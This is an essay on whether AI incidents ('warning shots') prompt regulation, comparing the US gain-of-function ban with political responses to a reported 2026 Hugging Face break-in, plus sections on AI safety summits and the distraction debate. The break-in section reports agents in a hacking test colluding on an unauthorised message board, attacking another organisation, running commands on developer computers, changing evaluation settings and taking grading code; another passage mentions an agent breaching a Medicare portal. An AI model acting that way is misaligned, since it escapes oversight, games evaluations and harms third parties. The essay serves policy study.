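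The ban also lacks a clear standard. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of pathogens, while the new one relies on experts to judge how dangerous an experiment could be. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the result could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". A society of microbiologists told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer laboratories instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers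 thought was at odds with its mission.

Much depends on detailed guidance that funding agencies had to issue by 17 November 2026. It isn't clear whether they met that deadline. The projects NIH paused in 2025 will stay paused until it has its own requirements in place, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

All this counts against the view that a warning shot changes nothing. The American government eventually banned federal funding, which is roughly what Soares said governments could easily do. But the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began, even though hardly anyone had a commercial reason to resist it, which is why Soares chose the case. Governments may not have that long with AI. At the rate Barnett cited, the computation needed for a given capability falls about a hundredfold in five years. A government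 that took five years to ban a dangerous kind of model would then have to police far smaller clusters of chips to enforce the ban.

The pandemic also doesn't explain the ban by itself. The Biden administration faced the same pandemic and chose stricter reviews. The ban came from an administration whose health secretary and NIH director both believed that gain-of-function research had created the COVID-19 virus. Officials' beliefs about the pandemic's origin mattered as much as the pandemic itself. An AI accident might likewise lead one government to adopt strong rules and another only to form a committee.

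### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test and were meant to work in isolation, but METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI says five agents also ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

No one was reported hurt, but hundreds of agents had worked together against their developer's wishes, and the company itself called the break-in a "warning shot". That made the event harder to dismiss as a minor bug, as Gwern had expected people to dismiss any AI warning. Officials can still treat it as either a failure of computer security or an early case of AI systems escaping human control, and the first interpretation calls for much milder laws.

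The main political responses so far are:

- **A request.** On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that it was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.
- **A bill.** Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a federal AI safety board. Their bill binds nobody unless Congress passes it.
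- **A statement and a plan.** An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

None of these is a rule in force. The European inquiries and California's lawsuit have legal force, but they rely on laws that already existed.

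OpenAI's request is the most specific of the three. It would extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, where the break-in began, and make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, also describes it as a call to expand the law's safeguards. But OpenAI wants the law to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. By that definition, the attack on Hugging Face would count and the intrusion into OpenAI's own computers would not, although the second is at least as worrying to someone who fears loss of control. (OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get round a developer's internal security.)

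The request fits Larsen and Shah's 2022 expectation that a warning shot would matter mainly through its effect on AI companies. Within about a month, a company that had fought the law was asking to expand it. Its motives may be mixed, since a new duty would also bind its competitors, and public anger gives it a reason to look cooperative. It also made the request ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left lawmakers little time to act in 2026.

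The Australian case shows a simpler problem, which is that a government can't respond to a warning it hasn't heard. Australia didn't hear this one for about three months. Anyone who expects warning shots to produce strong laws therefore needs incident reporting, even if it looks like a minor measure.

Less than five months have passed since the break-in, so it is too soon to conclude that governments won't respond. Five months into the COVID-19 pandemic, no government had banned gain-of-function research either. A better test will be whether California amends SB 53 in 2027 and whether Congress passes any AI legislation.

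### Statements, summits and reports

If officials' existing beliefs shape how they respond to a crisis, what they hear beforehand matters. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies.

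Opinion had moved fast. When Soares's essay appeared seven months earlier, a reader's prediction market gave a 7 per cent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. ChatGPT came out the following month, and its success, rather than any accident, seems to have changed many researchers' minds.

The table sets out what followed the statement and the later efforts to put AI risk in front of governments.

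| Event | What followed | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Britain announced a summit on AI safety eight days later, and the president of the European Commission quoted the statement that September | It reached heads of government, but Britain had already promised £100 million for an AI taskforce |
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | The United States, China and others signed a declaration on AI risks and backed a scientific report | Strong for the report, which governments commissioned there |
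| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks | Fairly strong, because many then did so |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration | Little sign of progress on safety |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 and 2026 | Officials and researchers took up its account of the evidence | Clear for vocabulary, but hard to show for any decision |

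The Seoul promises have the clearest link to a law. Companies agreed to publish frameworks, most of the leading ones did, and California then made publication compulsory. The summit may have made this requirement easier to accept, because companies had already promised to publish. It may also have lowered the standard, since the law lets each company write its own framework.

The statement can't have caused the creation of the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, probably the most capable body of its kind in any government. Ministers had announced the taskforce a month before the statement appeared, though the statement may have helped to turn it towards extreme risks.

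The *International AI Safety Report* has given governments a shared account of what AI can do and where experts disagree. It doesn't recommend policies, so a direct link to a law would be surprising. Ziosi and colleagues used its best-known idea, the evidence dilemma, to explain the purpose of SB 53, but they wrote after the law had passed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which some AI researchers hold up as a model, published its first report in 1990. Governments signed a climate convention two years later, but emissions kept rising for decades.

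A more demanding appeal had less success. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. No leading laboratory paused. Doing so would have cost the companies money and put them behind competitors, whereas signing a sentence about priorities did neither.

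### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Some critics think this kind of agenda-setting does harm even when it works. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that funders and researchers have limited time. They think treating extinction from AI as a global priority would therefore take attention from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers, as well as from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

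They compare the case for worrying about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the danger would outweigh everything else, however unlikely. They regard extinction by a rogue superintelligence as very unlikely. They think research on it should continue but rank below harms that are already happening.

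The comparison is fair to some arguments about existential risk but not to the economic ones. Shulman and Thornley put a finite price on the lives of Americans alive today, and a person who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe isn't relying on a tiny probability. Richards and colleagues also point out that society spends little on asteroids because an impact is unlikely. But governments have found nearly all the largest nearby asteroids without making them a global priority, which shows that a useful response can be cheap.

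Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply to the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They break the argument into claims about the effects of talking about extinction, and ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it takes attention from present harms.

- **It attracts investment.** Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better.
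- **It lets technology executives dominate the debate.** They are prominent in it, but executives in many industries dominate debates about regulation, and academics and campaigners signed the 2023 statement too.
- **It lets companies steer discussion towards the future.** The evidence for this is thin, and frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation.
- **It leads politicians to legislate for the future.** In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

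They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may not reduce the risk of extinction.

One of the critics is a vice president at Google, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so both sides have interests here. The evidence suggests that interest in present harms held steady or grew while people talked about extinction. But nobody can observe whether present harms would have received still more attention without that talk, which limits what either side can conclude.

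The critics' case depends on warnings. Richards and colleagues think humanity can safely give superintelligence lower priority because it would have to pass several checkpoints first, such as a fully automated economy or AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Each would show that the danger was becoming real and give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints after superintelligence exists offer little protection, because such a system could manipulate the people guarding them. Earlier checkpoints are more promising, but they help only if governments act on them. If governments take as long to respond as they did with pathogen research, waiting for a checkpoint is much riskier than Richards and colleagues suggest.

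The conflict is also smaller for some policies than for others. Restricting the open release of models might make AI safer, but it might also make AI less transparent and help the largest companies, as Richards and colleagues fear. A requirement to monitor agents during testing would protect companies like Hugging Face now and warn governments early of anything worse.

### Whether small laws lead to larger ones

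Supporters of light rules often hope these will make stronger rules easier to pass. The supporter of a worldwide ban who reviewed such rules found the research on this inconclusive. The most rigorous relevant work seemed to be a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues of the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. In the best-known experiment, from 1966, researchers asked Californian householders to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Of those who agreed, about three-quarters later accepted a huge, ugly sign on their lawn, compared with fewer than one in five householders who had received no earlier request.

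Beaman and colleagues combined the experiments that followed and found mixed evidence, with some results in the opposite direction. Campaigners could learn little about legislatures even from a strong effect. The experiments studied individuals, who may agree to a second request because agreeing to the first made them see themselves as helpful. A legislature's members change at elections, and an industry that lost the first vote can spend more on fighting the second, whereas no lobbyists urged the householders to refuse the sign.

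Historical cases are more relevant to the question, but when a strong law follows a weak one, growing public demand for regulation may have produced both.

In pathogen research, the 2026 ban replaced a series of policies that began in 2012, but the rules did not tighten steadily. The government paused some experiments in 2014 and let them resume in 2017. Critics demanded a ban because they thought the weaker rules had failed. A small AI law might also lead to a larger one by failing publicly, whereas one that appeared to work might reduce the demand for anything stronger.

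In California the stronger bill came first, and SB 53 followed after it was vetoed. Psychologists call the equivalent tactic between individuals "door-in-the-face", in which a refused large request makes a smaller one seem reasonable. Campaigners who ask for a ban may therefore help people who want a transparency law, whether or not they intend to.

SB 53 did make one later step easier. After the break-in, OpenAI could ask California to extend a law that already put an office in charge of incident reports, instead of proposing a new system. But the break-in prompted the request, and without it the law might have stayed as it was for years. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, so researchers will eventually be able to check whether states with a transparency law later pass stronger rules more often than comparable states without one. Even if they do, the reason may be that the states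 that acted first were already keener on regulation.

### Proposals that nobody promotes

A warning can produce a good law only if somebody has one ready. One campaigner who worked on model AI legislation estimates that the field has at least three researchers for every advocate, and says that as a result many sound proposals never reach anyone with the power to adopt them. At that ratio, the number of advocates would at least double if one in three researchers became an advocate.

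The campaigner found that congressional staff often asked questions that academic papers rarely answer, such as which government department would run a proposed new office. The campaigner's group had to study how the departments worked, and learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology did not want to enforce AI safety rules. A busy politician is more likely to adopt a three-page bill than a long paper comparing options. Much of the research also depends on charitable money that can pay for only a little lobbying, although researchers can still say which policy they think would work best.

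The ratio is one campaigner's estimate, and nobody knows what the right one would be. More advocates would help little if the sceptics are correct that no one yet knows what to ask for. Some proposals do reach lawmakers, since three states have passed transparency laws and Congress has had a bill on tracking chips. Governments have also since taken up one of the campaigner's eleven neglected ideas, a hotline between countries for AI incidents. But the campaigner wrote that no one had worked out in detail who should staff it, which incidents would justify a call, or what the United States should do if China didn't answer. Two months after agreeing to set up such a channel, the two governments still hadn't publicly settled even who would staff it.
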